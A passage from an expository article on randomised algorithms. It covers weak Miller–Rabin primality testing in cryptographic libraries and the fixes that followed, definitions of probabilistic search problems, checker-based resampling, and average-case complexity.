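| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | 4⁻ᵗ | always, for t up to 101 | Fixed bases |
| JSBN 1.4 | below 2⁻ᵗ | always | Bases from a fixed list |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 and LibTomCrypt 1.18.1 | 4⁻ᵗ | always | Bases from a fixed list |
| Cryptlib 3.4.4 | none given | always | Bases from a fixed list |

WolfSSL had taken its test from LibTomMath and accepted the same composites.

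Using too few rounds is the mildest of these weaknesses, because a composite still passes each round at most a quarter of the time and the caller can ask for more rounds. Botan and Bouncy Castle's C# version used random bases and achieved the error rate that their callers requested. But Bouncy Castle's own check of Diffie–Hellman numbers requested only one round, which a chosen composite passes one time in four, and Botan's less strict check requested six, for a pass rate of 1 in 4,096. If a program silently rejects bad numbers and lets the server try again, a malicious server has an even chance of getting past six rounds within 2,839 attempts.

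Extra rounds don't help when the bases come from a fixed list and the number was chosen to pass with all of them. JSBN, a JavaScript library, chose its bases at random, but only from the 168 primes below 1,000. Albrecht and colleagues produced a 4,279-bit composite that passes with every one of those primes, so it passes however many rounds the caller requests. This is consistent with the quarter bound, which counts all the bases from 1 to n − 1. For a number of that size, a quarter of the bases is far more than any list a programmer might write down.

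GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, drew its bases from the full range but restarted its random number generator from the same state for every test, so the bases depended only on n. A composite that passes each round a quarter of the time has about one chance in a billion of passing 15 rounds, but an attacker could search in advance for one that would. Albrecht and colleagues found a 1,024-bit example after 33,885 core-hours of computing, or nearly four years on one processor core. In the same way, they found composites that passed up to 13 rounds in versions of the Go language's library before 1.8.

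A composite that passes the primality test does not always break the encryption. OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman check requires both p and (p − 1)/2 to be prime, and the researchers' methods could not produce numbers that passed both tests and also made the key easy to find. They could produce a composite p that passed and made the key easy to find when a program relied on GMP at 15 rounds and didn't require (p − 1)/2 to be prime. Their example would always pass, even in a careful check of all the public numbers.

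Three libraries withstood the attempts: Crypto++, recent versions of Go, and Java for numbers of 100 bits or more. All three combine Miller–Rabin with a Lucas test, which checks a different property of primes. The standard combination, the Baillie–PSW test, uses one round of Miller–Rabin with base 2 and one Lucas test. Nobody has found a composite that passes it, and there are none below 2⁶⁴. Albrecht and colleagues recommend this test and cite an estimate that it takes about as long as three rounds of Miller–Rabin. They also recommend that libraries assume the worst case unless the user specifies that the numbers are random.

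### What the libraries changed

Several developers responded within months. Albrecht and colleagues report that WolfSSL switched to pseudorandom bases, and that Botan increased its rounds and added a Lucas test. Bouncy Castle replaced its check of Diffie–Hellman numbers with a list of approved ones. The developers of LibTomMath and LibTomCrypt planned to adopt Baillie–PSW. Cryptlib and Mini-GMP made no change at the time, and JSBN's developer did not reply. According to *Apple primes* (2018), the researchers also found a weakness in Apple's cryptographic library, which Apple fixed in October 2018.

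OpenSSL set its number of test rounds for the worst case. In October 2019, Roeckx (2019), in *[openssl] master update*, added a function for testing primes "that can't be misused", and credited the suggestion to Massimo and Paterson, two of the researchers. The new code runs at least 64 rounds, or 128 for numbers above 2,048 bits, even if a program specifies fewer. The manual page, OpenSSL's *BN_generate_prime*, now gives an error rate of 2⁻⁴³⁵ for a 1,024-bit number that OpenSSL generates itself, and at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for one of the same size that someone else supplies.

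GMP 6.2, released in January 2020, replaced the first 24 rounds of Miller–Rabin with Baillie–PSW. Eggert (2025) points out in *Unclear "15" in doc for mpz_probab_prime_p* that requesting any number of rounds below 25, including the 15 that the manual still gives as a reasonable minimum, therefore has the same effect.

The two fixes offer different kinds of assurance. Sixty-four rounds with fresh random bases have a proven error limit for every composite. Baillie–PSW uses no randomness, so a composite that passed once would pass every time. Albrecht and colleagues cite an argument by Pomerance, though not a proof, that infinitely many such composites exist. A reply in the June 2026 GMP mailing-list thread *Does the number of reps for mpz_probab_prime_p() really change much?* advises that further rounds are unnecessary for anyone who fully trusts the test and GMP's implementation. For numbers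 too large to have been checked exhaustively, that trust rests on nobody having found a counterexample.

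## Problems with many acceptable answers

In a search problem, an agent must find one acceptable answer for a given instance x. Choosing a prime for an encryption key is a search problem because any of an enormous number of primes will do, whereas whether a given number is prime is a yes-or-no question. Most tasks that people give to agents are search problems too, since many texts prove the same theorem and many programs sort a list. For a search problem, the success probability ρ(x) is the chance that a run produces any acceptable answer, and this changes what a user can gain from repeated runs.

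### Why voting fails

Suppose a solver gives one of 100 right answers, each equally likely, with total probability 2/3, and one particular wrong answer with probability 1/3. It reaches the usual threshold, but each right answer has a probability of only 1/150, so the wrong answer is fifty times as likely as any single right one.

On a yes-or-no problem, a majority vote over 47 runs would make this solver 99% reliable. Here the wrong answer appears about 16 times in 47 runs, while any single right answer seldom appears more than three times. A user who picks the most frequent output will therefore be wrong more than 99.99% of the time. If the user breaks ties at random, the chance of ending up with a right answer falls from 67% with one run to 59% with three.

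If the right answers differ only in form, like 1/2 and 0.5, a program can convert them to a common form before counting them. Two proofs that take different routes have no common form, so someone has to judge each one individually.

### Goldreich's definitions

Goldreich (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems*, looks for a class of search problems analogous to BPP. He starts with what he calls the naive definition, which requires some probabilistic polynomial-time (PPT) algorithm to output an acceptable answer with probability at least 2/3 on every instance that has one. This condition resembles the one for BPP, but Goldreich objects that it does not support error reduction, his term for amplification, because the user may be unable to recognise an acceptable answer.

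Without error reduction, the choice of threshold affects which problems count as solvable. Goldreich and Tell (2025), in *Complexity theoretic implications of pseudodeterministic algorithms for PPT-search problems*, construct a problem in which exactly two of the answers 1, 2 and 3 are acceptable on each instance. A random guess is right with probability exactly 2/3, so the problem meets the naive definition. They list all randomised programs and assign instances to each. If a program, on an instance assigned to it, gives one of the three answers with probability at least 2/3, they make that answer the wrong one.

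In a small variation of this problem, the wrong answer is always whichever of the three the assigned program gives most often. Every program then fails with probability at least 1/3 on its own instances. This version is solvable at a threshold of 2/3 but not at the slightly higher threshold of 0.67.

Goldreich considers four replacements for the naive definition, and each adds some way to evaluate answers.

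| Definition | What a run must output, with probability at least 2/3 | Does it support error reduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | An acceptable answer | No |
| With a checker | An acceptable answer | Yes |
| With a middle zone that counts as failure | A clearly valid answer | No |
| With a middle zone that counts as success | Any answer that is not clearly invalid | No |
| With a quality score | An answer of nearly the best possible quality | Yes |

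The checker is a second fast algorithm that receives x and a proposed answer y. It accepts y with probability at least 2/3 if y is acceptable and at most 1/3 if it is not. Because the checker outputs only yes or no, a majority vote over repeated checks can make it as reliable as the user likes. The user can then run the solver until an answer passes.

Goldreich considers this definition natural but too narrow, because it leaves out many approximation problems. Suppose the task is to estimate, to within 0.01, the share of a circuit's inputs on which it outputs 1. Random sampling easily produces good estimates. But a checker would also have to distinguish between an estimate that is off by exactly 0.01 and one that is off by slightly more, and sampling cannot do that quickly.

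A middle zone between valid and invalid answers removes this difficulty. We might call an estimate valid if it is within 0.01 of the truth and invalid if it is off by 0.02 or more. Goldreich says the answers in between are in "limbo". The checker must accept valid answers and reject invalid ones, but may do anything with answers in limbo. We must still decide whether a solver that outputs an answer in limbo has succeeded.

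If limbo counts as failure, more runs may not help. For example, if a solver outputs a valid answer two times in three and a limbo answer otherwise, and the checker accepts both, then the first answer to pass is valid with probability 2/3, no matter how many times the user runs the solver.

This definition also admits problems that a randomised program can solve but no deterministic program can, even with unlimited time. Goldreich's example asks for a string of n bits that no program much shorter than the string can produce. He counts no string as clearly invalid, so a checker may accept every string. A random string nearly always qualifies as a solution, but every deterministic program fails once n is large enough, because the program together with n would be a short description of its own output.

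If limbo answers count as successes, a solver can meet the requirement even if the checker rejects every answer it gives, for example by outputting limbo answers two times in three and invalid ones otherwise. Tell (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems and PPT-optimization problems*, shows that a similar definition is far too generous. Given any hard problem with checkable answers, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, one can add an extra bit to every answer and declare that all answers ending in 0 are in limbo. Under that definition, a program that just outputs 0 solves the new problem.

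Goldreich's last definition replaces the three zones with a quality q(x, y) between 0 and 1 for each answer y. The solver receives x and a whole number t, and must output an answer whose quality is within 1/t of the best possible. A second algorithm must estimate the quality of any answer to within 1/t. Each must succeed with probability at least 2/3 and run in time polynomial in t and the length of x.

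Error reduction runs the solver several times and keeps the output with the highest estimated quality. Suppose the user wants an answer within 0.1 of the best, and the best quality is 0.9. She sets the accuracy of both the solver and the quality estimator to 1/30. After five runs, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one output has a quality of 0.867 or more. She estimates each output's quality many times and takes the median, so all the estimates are very probably within 1/30 of the true values. The good output then has an estimate of at least 0.833. The output she keeps has an estimate at least that high, so its true quality is at least 0.8.

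Goldreich prefers this definition for two main reasons. He thinks searching for an answer makes little sense unless the searcher can evaluate what she finds, and a score lets her do so without a special rule for limbo. He also wants a class that stays the same when the error bound changes, which requires error reduction. But he writes that he has "no decisive argument" for his preference and cannot rule out a better alternative.

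Tell, who worked on the project with Goldreich, also finds the quality score cleaner, but he defends a version of the middle zone. In his version, a problem belongs to the class only if some fast algorithm finds clearly valid answers with probability at least 2/3. Other algorithms for the problem only have to avoid clearly invalid answers. Repeated runs can then bring the probability of a clearly invalid answer close to zero. Tell admits that this form of error reduction is not ideal, because it starts with an algorithm that finds clearly valid answers and ends with one that may output answers in the middle zone.

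He also proves that the two versions are equivalent, because a fast deterministic conversion turns any problem of one kind into a problem of the other, so he recommends using whichever is more convenient. Goldreich is less comfortable with the middle zone. In their joint paper, he calls Tell's version "somewhat unnatural" because it uses one notion of solving to decide which problems belong to the class and another to define what solving them means.

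### What a checker is worth

With a perfect checker, the user fails only if every try fails. A solver that succeeds 1% of the time succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which first reaches two-thirds at k = 110. A solver that succeeds two-thirds of the time fails five times in a row with probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4%. As with RP, any constant threshold above zero therefore defines the same class. Goldreich calls the choice of 2/3 "quite arbitrary" and suggests that 1/2 might have been nicer.

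Some real checkers come close to this ideal. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, contrast proof checkers, which accept only correct proofs, with unit tests. A unit test runs a program on a few inputs, so a program that fails on other inputs can still pass.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for the effect of such mistakes. Let τ be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A single try produces a right answer that passes with probability a = τρ(x), and produces any answer that passes with probability s = a + f(1 − ρ(x)). If the user makes N independent tries and picks at random among the answers that pass, then

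Pr [ the user ends up with a right answer ] = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of passing answers that are right, and the probability of success can't exceed it however many tries the solver gets. The second is the probability that at least one answer passes. The table applies the formula to the two solvers above, with a checker that accepts every right answer (τ = 1).

| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 1% solver: success in 110 tries | 1% solver: ceiling | Two-thirds solver: failure in 5 tries | Two-thirds solver: failure with unlimited tries |
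|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 100% | 0.41% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 64.0% | 91.0% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 44.7% | 50.3% | 0.89% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 2.75% | 2.44% |

A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers barely affects the two-thirds solver but makes the 1% solver unreliable. The 1% solver produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, and about one of those 99 passes, so about half of all passing answers are wrong. After 110 tries, the user has a right answer 45% of the time, a wrong one 44% of the time and nothing the other 11%. The 1% solver can reach a two-thirds success rate only if the checker accepts fewer than about one in 200 wrong answers.

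False rejections matter less than false acceptances. If the checker rejects half of all right answers but never accepts a wrong one, the 1% solver needs 220 tries instead of 110, and its chance of success still approaches 1 with more tries. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point, but note that a checker might reject every right answer to some problem.

A user often doesn't know ρ(x), but a long series of rejections suggests that it is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) concludes from this that an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false acceptance. Such an answer deserves a closer look than one that passes on the first try.

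The rate f also depends on which model produces the wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues took programs written by various language models, all of which had passed the standard tests in two collections of programming tasks, and ran much more extensive tests on them. The weaker models' programs failed the extra tests more often. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison, even with unlimited tries against the standard tests. When the harm from a faulty program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models the researchers examined, even with no penalty for extra tries.

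### Checking the same answer again

Goldreich's checker may be wrong a third of the time, a far higher error rate than any in the table. If the user checks each answer only once, the 1% solver's ceiling is about 2%. A majority vote over 47 checks raises it to about 53%, which is still below two-thirds. With 167 checks per answer, the majority is wrong less than one time in ten thousand, and the ceiling is at least 99%. Then 111 tries are enough to reach two-thirds, for a total of about 18,500 checks.

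Repeating the check works because the checker's margin holds for every answer and each check uses fresh randomness. A unit test normally gives the same verdict every time, so repeating it adds no information. Language models that judge answers do vary in their verdicts, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight such judges.

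Adding checks can even lower the ceiling. Suppose a solver is right half the time, and each check accepts a right answer with probability 0.9. One-fifth of the wrong answers are plausible, and each check accepts those with probability 0.6 and never accepts the rest. With one check per answer, f = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the ceiling is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.12), or 88%. With a majority vote over very many checks, every right answer passes, but so does every plausible wrong one, and the ceiling falls to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

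### Solvers that settle on one answer

Users don't need a checker if the solver nearly always returns the same correct answer. Gat and Goldwasser (2011) introduced such algorithms in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications* under the name "Bellagio"; most authors now call them pseudodeterministic. Each solvable instance must have one acceptable answer, called the canonical answer, that the algorithm outputs with probability at least 2/3.

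*Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) illustrates the difference with the task of splitting a network in two by removing as few links as possible. If ten computers form a ring, removing any two of the ten links splits it, so there are 45 best answers. An ordinary randomised algorithm may return different ones on different runs, but a pseudodeterministic algorithm must nearly always return the same one.

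Majority voting then works as it does for yes-or-no problems, no matter how many other right answers exist. But agreement between runs is not enough by itself. When runs of the solver with 100 right answers agree, they usually agree on the wrong answer. This could not happen with a pseudodeterministic algorithm, because its canonical answer must be right.

Gat and Goldwasser were thinking of cryptography, where several computers may need to generate the same public numbers or keys independently. The usual random search for a large prime gives each computer a different one. They could all take the smallest prime with n bits instead, but nobody has proved that a search for it always finishes in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs the same n-bit prime on each run with high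 probability, for infinitely many values of n but not for all.

Gat and Goldwasser also proved that a search problem has a fast pseudodeterministic algorithm exactly when a fast deterministic program can solve it given the answers to yes-or-no questions in BPP. If there is a pseudodeterministic algorithm, the program can find the canonical answer one bit at a time, using questions such as whether the seventh bit is a 1. These questions are in BPP because the randomised algorithm gives the right value of each bit with probability at least 2/3. Conversely, if there is such a program, a randomised algorithm can run it and answer each question by majority vote over repeated trials. Each question has one right reply, and the vote finds it almost every time. If the program uses 100 questions and each vote errs at most one time in ten thousand, every reply is right, and the output is therefore the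 same, at least 99% of the time.

Some search problems have no pseudodeterministic algorithm. Goldreich and Tell built their problem with three candidate answers to prove this. If a program gives an answer with probability at least 2/3, that answer is wrong on the instances corresponding to that program.

Their example has no checker, but the question is also unsettled for problems that fit Goldreich's quality-score definition. Consider an algorithm that estimates a circuit's share of 1s by sampling and rounds the result to the nearest tenth. If the true share is 0.31, nearly every run with a large sample returns 0.3. If it is 0.25, about half the runs return 0.2 and half return 0.3. These answers are equally good, but neither is returned in two-thirds of runs, and a larger sample does not help. Changing the rounding points causes the same problem for other circuits.

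Goldreich and Tell prove that a fast pseudodeterministic algorithm for this one estimation problem would yield one for every problem that fits the definition. Such an algorithm exists if and only if every promise problem in the extended version of BPP can be made an ordinary BPP problem by assigning a suitable yes or no to each input outside the promise. Nobody has proved or refuted either side of this equivalence.

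## Success on most instances drawn from a distribution

BPP and Goldreich's search classes require an agent to succeed on every instance. For many problems, nobody knows a fast algorithm that does so, and the hardest problems in NP have none unless P = NP. A program may still solve nearly all the instances that its users meet. Average-case complexity, the theory of such programs, dates from 1984. In *Average Case Complete Problems* (journal version 1986), Levin paired each problem with a probability distribution over its instances and asked which pairs are easy.

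Goldreich, in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, suggests that "typical-case complexity" might be a more accurate name than "average-case complexity", because the theory concerns how an algorithm behaves on typical instances, not its mean performance over all of them. He also contrasts the theory with promise problems. A promise problem fixes in advance which instances are excluded, whereas here the exceptions are whichever instances a particular algorithm fails on, provided they are rare under the task distribution D.

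### One probability inside another

Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, survey the theory and give definitions for randomised algorithms. Let L(x) be the right answer to a yes-or-no instance x, and let Dₙ be the distribution of instances of size n. A randomised heuristic algorithm with failure probability δ satisfies

Pr over x [ Pr over r [ A(x; r) ≠ L(x) ] ≥ 1/4 ] ≤ δ(n).

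The inner probability is over the coins r, with x fixed. An instance is good if the algorithm errs on it with probability below 1/4, so ρ(x) is above 3/4. The outer probability is over x drawn from Dₙ, and the definition limits the share of bad instances to δ.

On a bad instance, a heuristic algorithm may be wrong every time and give no warning. A randomised errorless algorithm can also output "don't know", and it must meet two conditions:

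- On every instance that Dₙ can produce, it gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/4.
- On all but a share δ(n) of instances, it outputs "don't know" with probability below 1/4.

A single run of an "errorless" algorithm may still give a wrong answer, but repetition makes such errors rare. Suppose we run the algorithm k times with fresh coins, report "don't know" if more than a third of the runs do, and otherwise report the majority of the remaining answers. The final answer can be wrong only if at least a third of all runs are wrong, and it can be "don't know" only if more than a third of the runs output that. A single run is wrong with probability at most 1/4, and on a good instance it outputs "don't know" with probability at most 1/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the final answer is therefore wrong with probability at most exp(−k/72), and the same bound holds for "don't know" on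 a good instance. With 332 runs, this bound is below 1%.

Bogdanov and Trevisan call the constant 1/4 arbitrary, though it has to be below 1/3. If it were exactly 1/3, an algorithm could output yes, no and "don't know" equally often on some instance, and no number of runs would reveal the right answer.

The main reason to keep the two probabilities apart is that repetition affects only the inner one. For a heuristic algorithm, a majority vote over 19 runs raises ρ(x) from 3/4 to 99% on the good instances, but the guarantee still allows the same share δ of bad ones. University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a set of lecture notes, points out that the share of instances an efficient algorithm solves cannot in general be amplified, so the statement of the problem has to specify it. (Some problems have a structure that lets a solver for most instances solve all of them, but that takes more than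 repetition.)

An average success rate over both instances and coin tosses doesn't show how many instances a program solves reliably. Suppose a deterministic errorless algorithm outputs "don't know" on 2% of instances, but its user always needs a yes or a no. If the program tosses a coin in those cases, its average error is 1%, but it has only a one-half chance of being right on each of those instances, and taking a majority vote over repeated runs won't help. If it instead gives the same answer in all those cases, choosing whichever is right more often, it is wrong on at most 1% of all instances and right every time on the rest. Both programs can have an average success of 99%, although the first solves 98% of instances reliably and the second 99%.

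### When more time reduces the failures

Levin's own definition concerned algorithms that are always right but sometimes slow. Stopping such an algorithm after a fixed time gives an errorless algorithm, which outputs "don't know" whenever the time runs out.

Bogdanov and Trevisan show that polynomial average running time is a poor criterion, because an algorithm can meet it on one computer and fail it on another that is only polynomially slower. Consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on all but 2^(n/2) of the n-bit inputs, and 2^(n/2) steps on the rest. At n = 100, the slow inputs add only one step to the average of about 10,000. Suppose a second computer needs the square of the number of steps on each input. On all but one input in 10¹⁵, it takes n⁴ steps, or 100 million, which is still polynomial. But the slow inputs alone raise the average above 10¹⁵.

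Levin's definition is equivalent to a trade-off between time and failures. For some polynomial p and some ε > 0, the share of instances of size n that take T steps or more must be at most p(n)/T^ε. If p(n) = n, ε = 1/2 and n = 100, a limit of 100 million steps guarantees an answer on 99% of instances, and a limit of 10 billion guarantees one on 99.9%. Raising the limit a hundredfold therefore cuts δ to a tenth, which repetition alone cannot do.

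### What an average guarantees

Testers often report only the average success μ, in which the two probabilities are already mixed. It still puts a lower limit on the share s of instances with ρ(x) ≥ t. The success probability is at most 1 on those instances and below t on all others, so

μ ≤ s × 1 + (1 − s) × t, and therefore s ≥ (μ − t) / (1 − t).

If an agent's average success rate is 90% and the threshold is two-thirds, the agent must reach the threshold on at least (0.9 − 0.667)/0.333, or 70%, of the instances. It may fall short on nearly 30%. No stronger guarantee is possible, because an agent that always solves 70% of the instances and solves each of the others with probability just under two-thirds has an average just under 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

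| Average success | Share sure to reach 1/2 | Share sure to reach 2/3 | Share sure to reach 3/4 | Share sure to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true share may be much higher. An agent with ρ(x) = 0.9 on every instance also averages 90%, and it reaches the two-thirds threshold on all of them. If a tester runs each of these two agents once on each of a thousand different instances, both will succeed about 900 times. To tell them apart, the tester has to run them several times on the same instance.

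The difference matters for majority voting. With enough votes, the agent with ρ(x) = 0.9 on every instance gets close to 100% success. An agent only known to average 90% is guaranteed only about 80% after voting, because ρ(x) may be just under one-half on a fifth of the instances.

Conversely, a two-level guarantee with threshold t implies an average success rate of at least t(1 − δ). With Bogdanov and Trevisan's threshold of 3/4 and δ = 1%, this lower bound is only 74%. A majority vote over 19 runs raises the success probability to at least 99% on the instances the guarantee covers, so the average is then at least 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%.

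### Right answers that certify nothing

An algorithm can be right on almost every instance without looking at any of them. In an example from the University of Ottawa notes, the task is to decide whether a network of n points contains a clique of size k, which is a group of k points that are all linked to one another. In the distribution, each pair of points is linked independently with probability 1/2. The expected number of cliques is the number of ways to choose k points, multiplied by the probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2) that all the links among them are present. With 1,024 points and k = 10, this is about 9.5 billion.

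In general, let k be log₂ n. For large n, more than 99% of random networks have at least one clique of this size. Proving this takes a further calculation, because a large expected number of cliques could come from a few networks that contain nearly all of them. A program that always answers yes is therefore right on more than 99% of random networks, so it counts as a heuristic algorithm with δ below 1% at any success threshold. But its answer is no evidence about any particular network, since it would also answer yes for a network with no links.

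An errorless algorithm exists for slightly smaller cliques, of size 0.99 log n. It picks a point, discards every point not linked to it, picks another from those that remain, and continues until none are left. Each step discards about half of the remaining points, so the process lasts about log n steps, and the chosen points form a clique. If the clique is large enough, the algorithm outputs "yes" and can give the clique as proof. Otherwise, it outputs "don't know".

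| Size of clique | Right answer for most random networks | Fast errorless algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 log n | Yes | Build a clique point by point |
| 1.01 log n to 1.99 log n | Yes | None known |
| 2.01 log n up to 10√n | No | None known |
| 10√n or more | No | Calculate the spectral norm of a matrix |

The last method represents the network as a matrix, with 1 for each linked pair, −1 for each unlinked pair and 1 along the diagonal. The spectral norm of this matrix measures how much it can stretch a vector. If the network contains a clique of size k, the norm is at least k, but for a random network of n points it is almost always at most 10√n. If the norm is below k, the algorithm can safely answer that there is no clique of size k. With a million points, this method works only for cliques of 10,000 points or more. However, a program that always answers no is already right on almost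 every network once k exceeds 40.

Goldreich is willing to count answers given without examining the input as solutions. His example is deciding whether the points of a random network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. A program that always answers no is wrong with exponentially small probability. He argues that if we want to ignore rare cases, we should excuse mistakes on them as well as slowness. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, calls "don't know" a benign fault and treats algorithms that may only fail this way separately from those that may give wrong answers. He did not know whether the two standards agree on whether all NP problems are easy on average.

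Goldreich's standard is reasonable if the instances come from D. If D is only a guess, an errorless algorithm is much safer. It outputs either the correct answer or "don't know" on every instance that D can produce, however unlikely, so a bad guess leads to more "don't know" outputs rather than more wrong answers.

### Which distribution?

A guarantee over D is useful only if D resembles the instances users meet. Impagliazzo objects that distributions arising in practice are often hard to describe, so results for "nice" distributions are a poor guide to real difficulty. Goldreich believes the uniform distribution is irrelevant to most natural applications.

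Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by splitting it around one of its items and then sorting each part in the same way. If it always splits around the first item, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for a thousand items in random order, but 499,500 if the items are already sorted. Li and Vitanyi (1992) point out in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the lists computers have to sort in practice are very likely to be sorted or nearly sorted already.

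A wrong D does limited damage if the real distribution is not too different. If no instance is more than c times as likely in practice as under D, theorists say that D dominates the real distribution, and the share of bad instances in practice is at most cδ. With δ = 1% and c = 5, that share is at most 5%. For Quicksort, no useful value of c exists because sorted lists are so rare under the uniform distribution.

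To avoid relying on a single D, theorists consider a class of distributions, usually the samplable ones. A distribution is samplable if some randomised algorithm, given n, always stops within a polynomial number of steps and outputs each instance x with exactly the probability Dₙ(x). In *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity*, Goldreich justifies this class by arguing that every instance we need to solve in real life presumably comes from some efficient process.

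Levin worked with a narrower class of distributions, in which a fast program can also calculate the total probability of all instances up to x in alphabetical order. He proved that a puzzle about extending a random row of matching tiles to a full square is as hard as any NP problem paired with such a distribution. If an algorithm solves the puzzle efficiently on average, then each of those pairs also has an algorithm that is efficient on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that Impagliazzo and Levin later extended this kind of result to all samplable distributions.

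Impagliazzo uses the name Heuristica for a world where NP problems are easy on average under every samplable distribution but still hard in the worst case. Finding the hard instances in this world is itself intractable. He illustrates this with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem he can't solve. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. Nobody knows whether we live in Heuristica.

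Even in Heuristica, an ordinary user could run into hard instances. Impagliazzo's example is a chip designer who wants the smallest circuit that performs a given function. A fast algorithm could check whether a circuit performs the function, and it would work for most circuits. But the designer cares about the smallest ones, which may be among the exceptions.

The size of δ also matters when someone is looking for failures. If δ is 1%, anyone who can draw instances from D and test the agent on them will find a failure after about a hundred draws on average. Goldreich's definition requires the failure share to be negligible, meaning that for every polynomial q it is below 1/q(n) once n is large enough. A polynomial number of random draws is then unlikely to turn up a failure.

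### A distribution under which the average is as bad as the worst case

The class of distributions must be restricted, because an unrestricted D could put all its weight on the instances that are hardest for a given algorithm. Li and Vitanyi prove the stronger result that a single distribution is nearly this hard for every algorithm.

The universal distribution makes simple instances far more likely than complicated ones, measuring simplicity by program length. Let K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. It is small for a string of a million zeros, but about a million for most strings of a million bits. The universal distribution gives x a probability of m(x) = 2^(−K(x)). No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total probability from exceeding 1. The universal distribution dominates every distribution P that a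 program can compute, or even only approximate from below, meaning that for each such P there is a constant c with m(x) ≥ P(x)/c for every x.

The theorem states that any algorithm that always halts has an average running time under m of the same order as its worst-case running time. The proof takes three steps:

1. For each size n, let w be the first instance on which the algorithm takes its longest time, T(n). A program can find w by running the algorithm on every instance of size n.
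2. Define P by moving all the probability that m gives to instances of size n onto w. A program can approximate P from below, so m(w) ≥ P(w)/c.
3. Among instances of size n, w therefore has a share of at least 1/c under m, and the average running time is at least T(n)/c.

Under the universal distribution m, the hardest instance is never very unlikely, because "the instance on which this algorithm is slowest" is a short description of it. Quicksort's average time under m is of order n², the same as its time on sorted lists.

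A similar argument applies to wrong answers. Bogdanov and Trevisan consider a fast deterministic algorithm that errs with probability at most 1/n³ on instances of size n drawn from the universal distribution. They show that it can make only finitely many mistakes, provided that some program, however slow, solves the problem. If the algorithm errs at size n, a program given n can find the first such instance, so about log n + 2 log log n bits are enough to describe that instance. Its probability is therefore at least on the order of 1/(n log² n), which exceeds the 1/n³ limit when n is large. The argument also works for a randomised algorithm that always halts in polynomial time, because a slow program can calculate ρ(x) by trying every sequence of coin tosses and so find the first bad instance. Under this distribution, a two-level guarantee with a small enough δ is a worst-case guarantee,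 apart from finitely many instances.

Nobody can use the universal distribution to test an agent, because no program can compute K(x). If one could, a slightly longer program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some enormous number and print it. That program would be shorter than the string's complexity allows, which is a contradiction. We could try to draw instances without computing K by tossing coins to write a program and taking its output. This gives roughly the right probabilities, but some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify which ones to abandon.

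The constant c does not depend on n, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program that approximates P. If that program has 100 bits, c may be about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, and the theorem guarantees nothing noticeable at practical values of n.

Li and Vitanyi nevertheless argue that their theorem matters in practice, because an instance drawn from a simple computable distribution usually has about the same probability under m. They conclude that averages under m, and therefore worst-case analysis, are more informative than averages under the uniform distribution. But the averages can differ greatly even when most probabilities are similar. For example, the lists that slow Quicksort down dominate its average under m but are too rare to affect its average under the uniform distribution. The argument is more convincing as a warning that a uniform sample will almost never include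 regular instances, such as sorted lists.

A version with a time limit is closer to something a tester could use. In *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, Antunes and Fortnow (2005) replace K(x) with the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a limited number of steps. The resulting distribution is samplable and universal among samplable distributions, under hardness assumptions that they call reasonable but that nobody has proved.

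## From success on most instances to success on every instance

A guarantee over a task distribution D allows an agent to fail on a small share of instances, and an adversary will look for those instances. Success on random instances can lead to success on every instance, or at least on instances from other distributions, but only under further conditions. These conditions concern the available algorithms, the structure of the problem, or how far the adversary can depart from D.

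### Yao's principle

Suppose a problem has three instances, and we have three deterministic algorithms for it, each of which fails on a different instance.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Algorithm 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Algorithm 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Equal mixture of the three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

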